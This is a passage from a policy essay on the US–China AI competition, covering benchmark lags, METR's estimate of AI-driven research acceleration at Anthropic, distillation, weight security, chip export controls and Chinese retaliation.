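Companies can also train for a public benchmark, on purpose or because its questions have leaked into their data, and they choose which results to advertise. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), but it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work, although outsiders can't check them. CAISI has no model to sell, but it is part of the US government, which likes to say that the US is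 winning.

Old tests can also hide a gap. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* treats each benchmark as belonging to an era, because once two models answer nearly everything correctly, the test can't show the difference between them. Even METR, an American non-profit that specializes in evaluating AI models, has found that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

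China caught up a good deal in 2025 and then stayed roughly the same distance behind, though the exact gap is harder to establish than the trend. In one count based on Artificial Analysis scores, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and in December 2026 it judged that its July estimate of 4 to 7 months had broadly held.

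A model that lags by six months can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A lead in hacking gives defenders some months of warning, which helps only if they use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

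### When progress speeds up

A lag measured in months can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. In 2026 Chinese models were an average of four months behind, which corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The American leaders were therefore gaining roughly 2 points a month. If their pace doubled to 4 points a month, the gap a year later would depend on how the Chinese companies responded. If they stayed four months behind, it would be about 16 points.

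| | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| **No speed-up: both gain 2 points a month** | 8 | 4 |
| **Americans gain 4, and Chinese companies still reach each score four months later** | 16 | 4 |
| **Americans gain 4, and Chinese companies still gain 2** | 32 | 8 |

Now that US companies are progressing twice as fast, an unchanged lag of four months puts Chinese models twice as far behind in ability as before. But the steady lag is also evidence that Chinese companies have doubled their pace, since otherwise it would have grown to eight months.

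Progress at one American company, Anthropic, seems to have sped up. METR staff spent 11 weeks there in the autumn of 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

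The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had a commercial reason to appear to be pulling ahead, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but readers have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see.

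*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the speed-up is much clearer in Anthropic's unreleased models than in its public ones. The gap between public models could therefore stay at three months while the gap between unreleased models widened. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but METR doesn't have the same access to them.

### Does a lead grow by itself?

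Anthropic expects its lead to compound, partly because each model helps to build the next. Ajeya Cotra's reading of the Anthropic study in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) shows how strong this effect might already be. Cotra works at METR and took no part in the study.

Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If only the methods have sped up, Cotra reasons, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *C*. In her simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). With the same chips, a company needs four times as much labour to double that rate and nine times as much to triple it. Each discovery is also harder than the last, so she guesses that AI now multiplies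 the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. She calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12. An earlier analysis by her colleague Kwa (2026) inferred a multiple of more than two from how much code the company was producing, and others at METR disputed even that.

By the same formula, a trailing laboratory with researchers and AI assistants as good as the leader's but a quarter of its experimental compute would make discoveries half as fast. To keep pace it would need four times the labour, and adding AI assistants would use the same scarce chips. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, the United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent. On these assumptions, the American lead should be growing.

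The formula leaves out the follower's main advantage: repeating a discovery is easier than making it. A company that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments, and it can often learn the method from a paper, an employee or the finished product. The public record for 2026 suggests that this has roughly offset the American advantages, because the lag did not lengthen during a year in which Anthropic's progress doubled. However, that record covers only one year and excludes the strongest American models. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If anything close to that happened, a three-month lag could matter more than a three-year lag did in the past.

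American companies may also find ways to improve that are harder to copy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models could learn continuously from their users' feedback. The developer of a model that people download and run privately never sees most of its users' feedback. Lambert has also argued that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

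### Published research and skilled people

Chinese companies have considerable expertise of their own. Z.ai's models go back to GLM-130B in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). Its recent progress came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. One common form is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 22 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company attributing every gain to post-training on the same base model. Moonshot likewise credits K3.1 Pro mostly to more reinforcement learning. Post-training lets a company improve its model in two or three months without paying to train a new one from scratch.

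Researchers in both countries publish many of the ideas behind AI models. The United States could slow the spread of these ideas only by persuading or forcing its laboratories and universities to publish less. The leading American companies already keep their most valuable methods secret, so this would mostly hurt universities and small companies, which depend on published work. If Chinese developers also began publishing less in response, American researchers would lose some of what they now get from China. Lambert regularly heard from AI researchers who were still using the Chinese model GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to run.

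Stricter visa rules for Chinese researchers would probably backfire. A 2025 Hoover Institution study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. American visa rules can't keep such people from learning their trade. Stricter rules would mainly affect Chinese researchers who want to work in the United States, and each one who goes home instead strengthens China's workforce at America's expense. Secrecy rules for the few employees who know a laboratory's best methods would do less damage.

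### Distillation

Developers routinely use distillation to make a small, cheap model from a large one. They send the stronger model many questions, keep the good answers, and adjust the weaker model's weights so that it gives those answers a high probability. A company distilling its own model can also train the weaker one to match the stronger one's probabilities, such as 70 percent for "yes" and 30 percent for "no", which teaches it how certain to be. A customer usually sees only the finished text, which carries less information, but can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use those grades in reinforcement learning.

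In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted some 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek in the same month. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation of American models.

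American companies can see who sent the questions but not what the senders did with the answers, and the volume of exchanges alone doesn't show how much the answers helped. If each exchange averaged 1,000 words, DeepSeek's would total 150 million words and MiniMax's 13 billion, while a frontier model's initial training uses trillions. Post-training needs much less, though. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts to remove most of the censorship from DeepSeek's R1. Improving a model's programming is harder than making it willing to discuss Tiananmen Square, but a few hundred thousand well-chosen examples could plausibly do it.

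Distillation would help explain why Chinese models follow American releases so closely, but imitation alone is unlikely to explain the performance of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. When the model launched, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its index of current models, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Moonshot could have begun by imitating American models and then gone further with its own reinforcement learning.

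The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the answers from American models. Only the Chinese developers could do this, and they have little reason to publish the results. American companies could instead cut off the accounts used to collect the answers and see whether the lag grew over the next few releases.

Cutting them off completely would be difficult. Companies can check customers' identities, share lists of suspicious accounts and look for thousands of accounts asking similar questions, but a determined buyer can spread its requests among resellers in other countries. Companies can also hide more of their models' reasoning. These measures would hinder independent researchers, who send large numbers of unusual questions when they test a model for bias or danger, and study its reasoning for signs of deception. The surest method is not to release the best models,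 but companies would then lose the revenue that funds the next ones.

Lambert shares Ding's worry about a broad definition of the offence, which could also apply to universities. A ban on fake accounts and large-scale evasion of a company's access limits would not affect most researchers. But if the law banned training on another model's outputs, a standard research method would become risky for people who obey the law, while a company in Beijing could keep using it beyond the reach of American courts. Anthropic's proposed law against large-scale covert copying is closer to the first, narrower rule, provided that Congress carefully defines both "covert" and "large-scale".

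### Theft of weights

A thief with a frontier model's weights would have the whole model, including abilities its owner had never released. If the thief had enough chips to run it, the lag between the two countries' best models would disappear immediately. The lag would return as the owner improved its model, unless the thief also had the people and compute to do the same. If progress is speeding up, a stolen model goes out of date sooner, but it may also help the thief with research in the meantime.

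The known progress of Chinese models can be explained without theft. Z.ai and Moonshot publish weights that anyone can examine, and each has improved its own models in steps. But a government that had stolen an American model might use it secretly for hacking or weapons research and never let a company release it, so the public record is weak evidence about whether this has happened.

Weights are somewhat easier to guard than an idea because they are large. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte each. If the computers holding them could send out no more than one megabyte a second in total, copying them over the network would take 32 days, long enough for guards to notice. An employee could still carry them out on a single large disk, so a laboratory would also have to restrict who could reach the machines and require more than one person to copy the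 weights.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, identified 38 kinds of attack in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They judged that resisting attacks by the most capable states would take years more work and government help. Tighter security slows a laboratory's own researchers, who need to experiment on the weights every day, and a company worried about its competitors will be reluctant to accept the delay unless they do too. Requiring the same security of all frontier developers would remove that objection. The requirement would have little effect on open research as long as it applied only to weights that a company had already decided to keep secret. Unlike a limit on publication or distillation, it would not stop anyone from using what others had chosen to share.

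## Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, 2022 to 2026

American administrations of both parties have relied mainly on export controls to stay ahead, because advanced chips are easier to control than ideas or models. Chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make, while ideas cross borders easily and a company can distil a rival's model over the internet. Officials have rewritten the rules almost every year to close the gaps that buyers and sellers found, and Beijing has responded with controls of its own.

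### The first rules and their revisions

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan announced the maximum-lead doctrine. They restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as a turning point. Before then, the United States had usually agreed on its controls with other governments and changed them only when a threat or a technology changed, and it had not used them as leverage in negotiations. The new controls were unilateral and were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI.

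The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share their results constantly, so slow links make a cluster less useful. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, which had the processor of its restricted A100 chip but slower links. A year later the US government removed link speed from the test, as Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* explains, and the A800 became illegal to sell to China without a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power.

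The December 2024 revision extended the controls to the memory that AI chips need. It also added 140 Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean entities to a blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. *New controls to deter China’s chip advancements include extraterritorial measures* (Fortnam, 2024) reports that the revision also expanded American restrictions on goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

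### Why the allies have to agree

No country makes advanced AI chips by itself. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. China has had the most trouble replacing two parts of this chain.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the smallest features of a chip using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has never delivered one to China. Chinese factories use older machines with 193-nanometre light. These can print very small features if the factory exposes the same layer several times, but every extra exposure takes time and spoils some of the chips. If 95 percent of chips survive each exposure, about 81 percent survive four.

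The other is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Suppose a model must read 100 gigabytes of weights to produce each word. The memory in Nvidia's H200 delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, so one chip can write at most 48 words a second for one user, however fast its processor is. A Chinese chip with a good processor and poor memory would spend much of its time waiting for data. Anthropic counts the inability to make this memory at scale among China's main weaknesses.

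If the United States alone stopped selling chipmaking tools to China, Japan's Tokyo Electron could take over its American competitors' orders, and China would lose very little. Washington has used pressure and rewards to prevent this. It claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, such rules have effectively stopped ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling advanced tools to Chinese customers. The December 2024 revision exempted countries that adopted matching controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

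US allies bear much of the cost of the controls. ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China. Anthropic wants tighter rules on selling and servicing older lithography machines, which would mainly affect ASML and its Japanese competitors. None of the leading AI developers is Dutch or Japanese, and a "democratic lead" in AI is at present an American lead that depends on allied companies turning down business. The Dutch and Japanese governments may think the lost sales are worthwhile for their own security, but they have more reason than Washington to ask when the controls will end.

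### Selling the H200

Trump returned to the margin doctrine for chips in December 2025, when he allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, but it was a generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's best series at the time. Nvidia has since begun selling the next generation, Vera Rubin, so the H200 is now two generations behind. The margin has widened without any change in the rule, which is how the doctrine is meant to work.

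Nvidia had to send its China-bound H200 chips through the United States so that the US government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The reason is probably that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

A lead in chip quality does not guarantee a lead in AI models, because a developer can make up for older chips by buying more of them if it has the electricity to run them. Roughly two H200s can do the work of one Blackwell chip, and China has plenty of electricity. An effective lead therefore requires limits on the number of chips exported as well as their quality, just as the American law on Israel's military edge covers both quantity and quality.

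Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He said Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will learn to build on Chinese ones and may never return to American ones. That is a serious argument, but Nvidia also wanted the sales. Trump had a financial interest too, since he held Nvidia shares worth as much as $62 million before Huang left, according to a headline that accompanied The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). The AI laboratories have the opposite interest, because controls hold back their Chinese competitors and leave more chips for the laboratories to buy.

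In January 2026, while the administration was issuing the rules for H200 sales, the House of Representatives voted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that the two steps sent mixed signals about what the United States was trying to achieve.

Beijing was reluctant to buy. Its regulators had questioned whether Nvidia's chips contained back doors, and each H200 order could have gone to a Chinese chipmaker instead. Sales eventually began, and Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping them, and it left China out of its forecast for the next quarter. Its interim chief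 executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). China accounted for about 2 percent of it, so the sales mattered little to Nvidia, but they could have mattered much more to China. If Huawei makes 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, chips worth 2 percent of Nvidia's output could provide up to half as much computing power as Huawei does. The true figure is probably lower, because older chips provide less computing power per dollar.

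American critics thought the sale would help China's AI developers, while Beijing feared it would hurt China's chipmakers. Both could be right, because the developers gain computing power at once and the chipmakers lose customers over several years. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2028 should worry more about the developers' gain, but accepting the sale to keep Huawei weak might make sense if the contest is expected to last decades.

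### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained American chips that the US government never approved for sale to them. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. The charges are unproven, but the alleged diversion was worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the autumn quarter. Anthropic, which describes the case, also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

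In another case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, came under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a Megaspeed executive, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The affair is not evidence that Nvidia helped anyone smuggle chips, but it made it harder for the company to present itself as a neutral judge of its customers. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board has since set up a committee on national security and export controls, to which its compliance staff now report. A Beijing analyst quoted in the article expects the company to become too cautious and lose its competitive edge.

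Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them, and usually legal. Export law covered the shipment of chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that Nvidia could not ship to China, then rent them to a company in Beijing. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

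A House bill of January 2026 would let the government extend its export controls to remote use of American technology when that use could seriously threaten national security, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The bill passed the House by 369 votes to 22 but was still pending in the Senate in May.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The administration acted without the Senate on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access as Trump left for a summit with Xi in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Reuters describes the department as under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling and failed to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres.

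The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre's owner also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Owners already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

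Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Running at 40 percent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster of that size would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a figure regulators often use to identify frontier models. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough computing power for research and small models, but not enough to train a frontier model in one foreign data centre.

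A company might try to rent 700 chips in each of several places, but the rule counts data centres together if they are linked and work as a unit, which training would normally require. Separate small clusters would be more useful for running finished models for customers than for training.

The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and videos. The bureau says these do not pose the same threat. But ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommendation systems and also trains some of China's best AI models, and much of the same hardware can do both. Inspectors will therefore need to know what the chips in a ByteDance data centre have been computing, which is much harder to check than where they are.

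Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high. The bureau exempts American companies that report their shipments. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a supplier with a licence to get chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import by filing a report. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their chip purchases.

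Two other changes have received less attention. The rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at advanced factories abroad. It also formally cancels a Biden-era rule, announced in January 2025 but never enforced, that would have required licences for chips worldwide and for the export of some model weights. According to Reuters, the long delay in replacing that rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips flow to data centres used by Chinese companies.

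In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the new rule and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This is a plain statement of the maximum-lead doctrine. The rule is more flexible, because the bureau will consider each application from a data centre individually and can grant many licences or very few, depending on relations with Beijing. Some in Congress want to give the bureau less discretion. The bills that American Action Forum lists, among them the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the Chip Security Act, would put stricter controls into law.

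### What the controls have achieved

Anthropic cites a projection in which Huawei's output falls from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's in a year. This could happen even if Huawei made more chips. If Nvidia's output tripled, for example, Huawei's could grow by 50 percent and still fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's. The projection also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, as well as Google and Amazon, which make their own chips. It is good evidence that China cannot soon match American supply, but weak evidence about whether China's chip industry is progressing.

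Anthropic cites a second estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions further. In AI compute received since 2022, the American advantage is already about seven to one.

Increasing the American advantage in computing power from sevenfold to 11-fold might help less than it seems. In the simple model of research that Cotra used, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of computing power. If the two countries had equally good researchers, a sevenfold advantage would let American companies make discoveries 2.6 times as fast as Chinese ones, and an 11-fold advantage 3.3 times as fast, an improvement of about a quarter. The effect could be larger if AI systems do more of the research, because they also run on chips.

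The present advantage has produced a lead of about three months on general tests. Critics can take this as evidence that chips matter less than Washington believes. Supporters reply that the controls have never been properly tested, because Chinese companies have kept up by renting and smuggling American chips and by distilling American models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls have helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead while Chinese companies find workarounds. The new rule will provide a better test. If it cuts off most rented chips and the lead is still three months at the end of 2027, the supporters' explanation will be much less convincing.

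Anthropic reports that leaders of top Chinese laboratories cite a shortage of compute as a chief constraint, blame the export controls for it, and worry about falling further behind. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". These people know their own business, and the claim doesn't flatter them. But they also have reasons to stress the shortage, since it gives them an excuse for trailing American competitors and an argument for subsidies and, for some companies, for Beijing to let them import more chips. Their statements are strong evidence that compute is scarce in China, but weaker evidence of how many months the scarcity delays them.

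### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

On one view, American export controls have given the Chinese chip industry a protected home market that Beijing could not create alone. Before 2022, Chinese technology companies mostly bought Nvidia's chips because they were better, and the state could not easily make them choose Huawei's. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no alternative, and those customers pay for the development of its next chip and report faults in its current one. Engineers who would have written software for Nvidia's chips now write it for Huawei's.

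Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily through its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip investment fund. This shows that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway, but not that Chinese companies would have bought the resulting products. A better reply is that customers and money aren't enough to produce an EUV machine, which took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop. The Chinese cloud executive who wanted American chips also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow self-sufficiency.

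The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips when Washington offered them, which suggests that the chips threatened Chinese chipmakers. It seems to have accepted slower progress in AI for a while in return for a stronger chip industry later.

Controls on American chips give Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese ones, while controls on foreign tools make Chinese chips harder to manufacture. To slow China's chip industry as much as possible, the United States should withhold the tools and sell the chips. To slow China's AI as much as possible over the next two years, it should withhold both. Nvidia's position is close to the first policy, and Anthropic's is the second. The first policy depends on China buying the chips, and Beijing has shown that it can refuse them.

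Ding's warning that the harm from export controls could outlast a short lead therefore applies mainly to controls on chips. Controls on tools are the safer choice, because they hold back China's chip industry whether AI transforms the balance of power soon or decades from now.

### Retaliation

China once had few ways to answer American controls in kind. It has since copied many American methods, and it controls materials the rest of the world needs. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics.

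| | American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2024** | Limits on memory and tools, and 140 blacklisted entities | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| **April 2025** | Steep tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths |
| **September and October 2025** | Controls on companies that blacklisted ones half own | Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing them |
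| **November 2025** | One-year delay of the ownership rule | One-year suspension of the October controls |
| **August 2026** | Restrictions on Chinese companies | Tighter controls on drones, and countermeasures against six US entities |
| **October 2026** | Sanctions on Chinese AI companies | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies |
| **November 2026** | Rule on remote access | Threat of countermeasures |

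The measures in a row are not always cause and effect. China introduced the rare-earth licences of April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs rather than the chip controls, and there were several motives for the October 2026 draft. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported Beijing's objection to the sanctions five days after the draft came out.

The link between American and Chinese controls is clearest in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to any company in which blacklisted companies together held at least 50 percent. Ten days later China announced its broadest controls yet. The Chinese trade scholar Cui describes this sequence in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. A Chinese spokesman presented the measures partly as a response to the American rule, according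 to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

China's measures closely resembled the American ones. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* notes that they included a 50 percent ownership rule. They also claimed authority over goods made abroad. The law firm Freshfields explains that a foreign product could need a Chinese licence if controlled rare earths from China made up 0.1 percent of its value. A chipmaking machine worth $100 million would meet that threshold if it contained $100,000 worth of these rare earths.

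Within a month both governments had backed down. The law firm Pillsbury says China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026 and promised American users general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. The United States postponed its ownership rule until 9 November 2026, according to MLex's *US delays new export control restrictions after China deal*. China's April 2025 licensing requirements for rare earths stayed in force, as did the main American controls on chips and tools.

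A simple calculation shows why one round might end this way while the underlying controls survive. Suppose a new American control lowers the United States' payoff by 1 and China's by 3. If Washington subtracts a fraction *r* of China's payoff from its own, the control is worth −1 + 3*r* to it, which is positive when *r* exceeds one third. If China then retaliates with a measure that lowers the United States' payoff by 3 and its own by 1, each side has lost 4 in total, and the gap between them is the same as before the control. Washington's result is now −4 + 4*r*, which is negative unless it minds China's gains as much as it values its own.

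The ownership rule seems to have left both countries worse off. It brought retaliation severe enough that both preferred to undo the round, so the round was not zero-sum. The chip controls also leave both countries poorer in the short run, because they cost Nvidia and ASML sales and deny Chinese developers computing power. But Washington has kept them through every truce, presumably because it thinks China has not yet found a response that hurts America as much as the controls hurt China.

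Chinese retaliation, like American controls, has the drawback of encouraging its targets to find other suppliers, so each threat is most powerful before a government carries it out. A buyer who fears losing Chinese rare earths has reason to open mines and refineries elsewhere, just as a Chinese company that fears losing Nvidia's chips has reason to buy Huawei's.

The August 2026 round did less visible damage. China tightened its controls on drones and their main components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasures list. The state-owned China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes the package as a response to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies. Businesses in both countries lost customers or suppliers, and neither government won a concession as clear as the one in 2025.

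China's draft of 16 October 2026 would extend its export controls from materials to AI itself. It would ban the export of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of AI agents for defence or critical infrastructure (PBS News, *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI*, 2026). It would also restrict the export of some chip designs and the most capable models. According to 荣's Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a model would be restricted if it met any one of three criteria: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best.

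Most foreign users would notice little change, because the draft exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Anyone who has downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has more than two trillion parameters, can keep using it. The draft mainly affects selling technology or whole companies to foreigners, and installing models abroad that their developers have not openly released.

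Beijing had already stopped one such sale. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The order deprived Meta of the technology and Manus's owners of the money. China kept a valuable company, but future founders may leave the country before they have built anything whose sale regulators could block.

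Parts of the draft would make both countries safer. The exports it would ban include AI systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves, which the United States has no reason to want on the world market. The commerce ministry said that preventing such misuse was one of its aims. The United States has also tried controlling models directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted. If both governments restricted only the most dangerous capabilities, each would gain from the other's controls. Restrictions on ordinary research and investment would make both countries poorer, and they are harder to undo than a halt in shipments because the researchers and investors will have found other partners.

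China threatened countermeasures against the American rule on remote access the day after it came out. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry saying the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Yet on 24 November the ministry extended a separate suspension of its curbs on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) presents this as an effort to protect the truce after the Shenzhen summit.

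The extension lasts only until 27 January 2027. Beijing renewed its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls on 9 November, and that suspension ends on 10 January. Both dates fall before the American deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies. Beijing can still withhold minerals if Washington refuses most of the licences, and Washington can still grant more licences if Beijing keeps exporting minerals.

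## The contest to supply AI to other countries

The United States uses export controls to limit what China can buy, and it also competes with China to supply AI to other countries. China is in a stronger position in that competition than in developing frontier models, because many customers don't need the best model.

### One race or several

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, thinks the US and China are competing in four areas rather than in a single race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) lists them as the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards other countries use, and the integration of AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. Because a lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in another, Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies sell the most advanced services while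 Chinese companies spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology globally and put AI to work in machines. He warned that selling H200 chips to China could make this outcome more likely.

Kahl sees a weaker link between model quality and foreign sales than Anthropic does. He thinks the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally at drafting text, translating documents, writing routine code and running customer service chatbots.

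Chips link these races more closely than Kahl's list suggests. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* points out that companies need computing power to serve customers as well as to train models. A Chinese developer that is short of chips at home will struggle to run a model for millions of users abroad. Open-weight models partly solve that problem, because the customer supplies the chips.

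### How a new technology makes a country powerful

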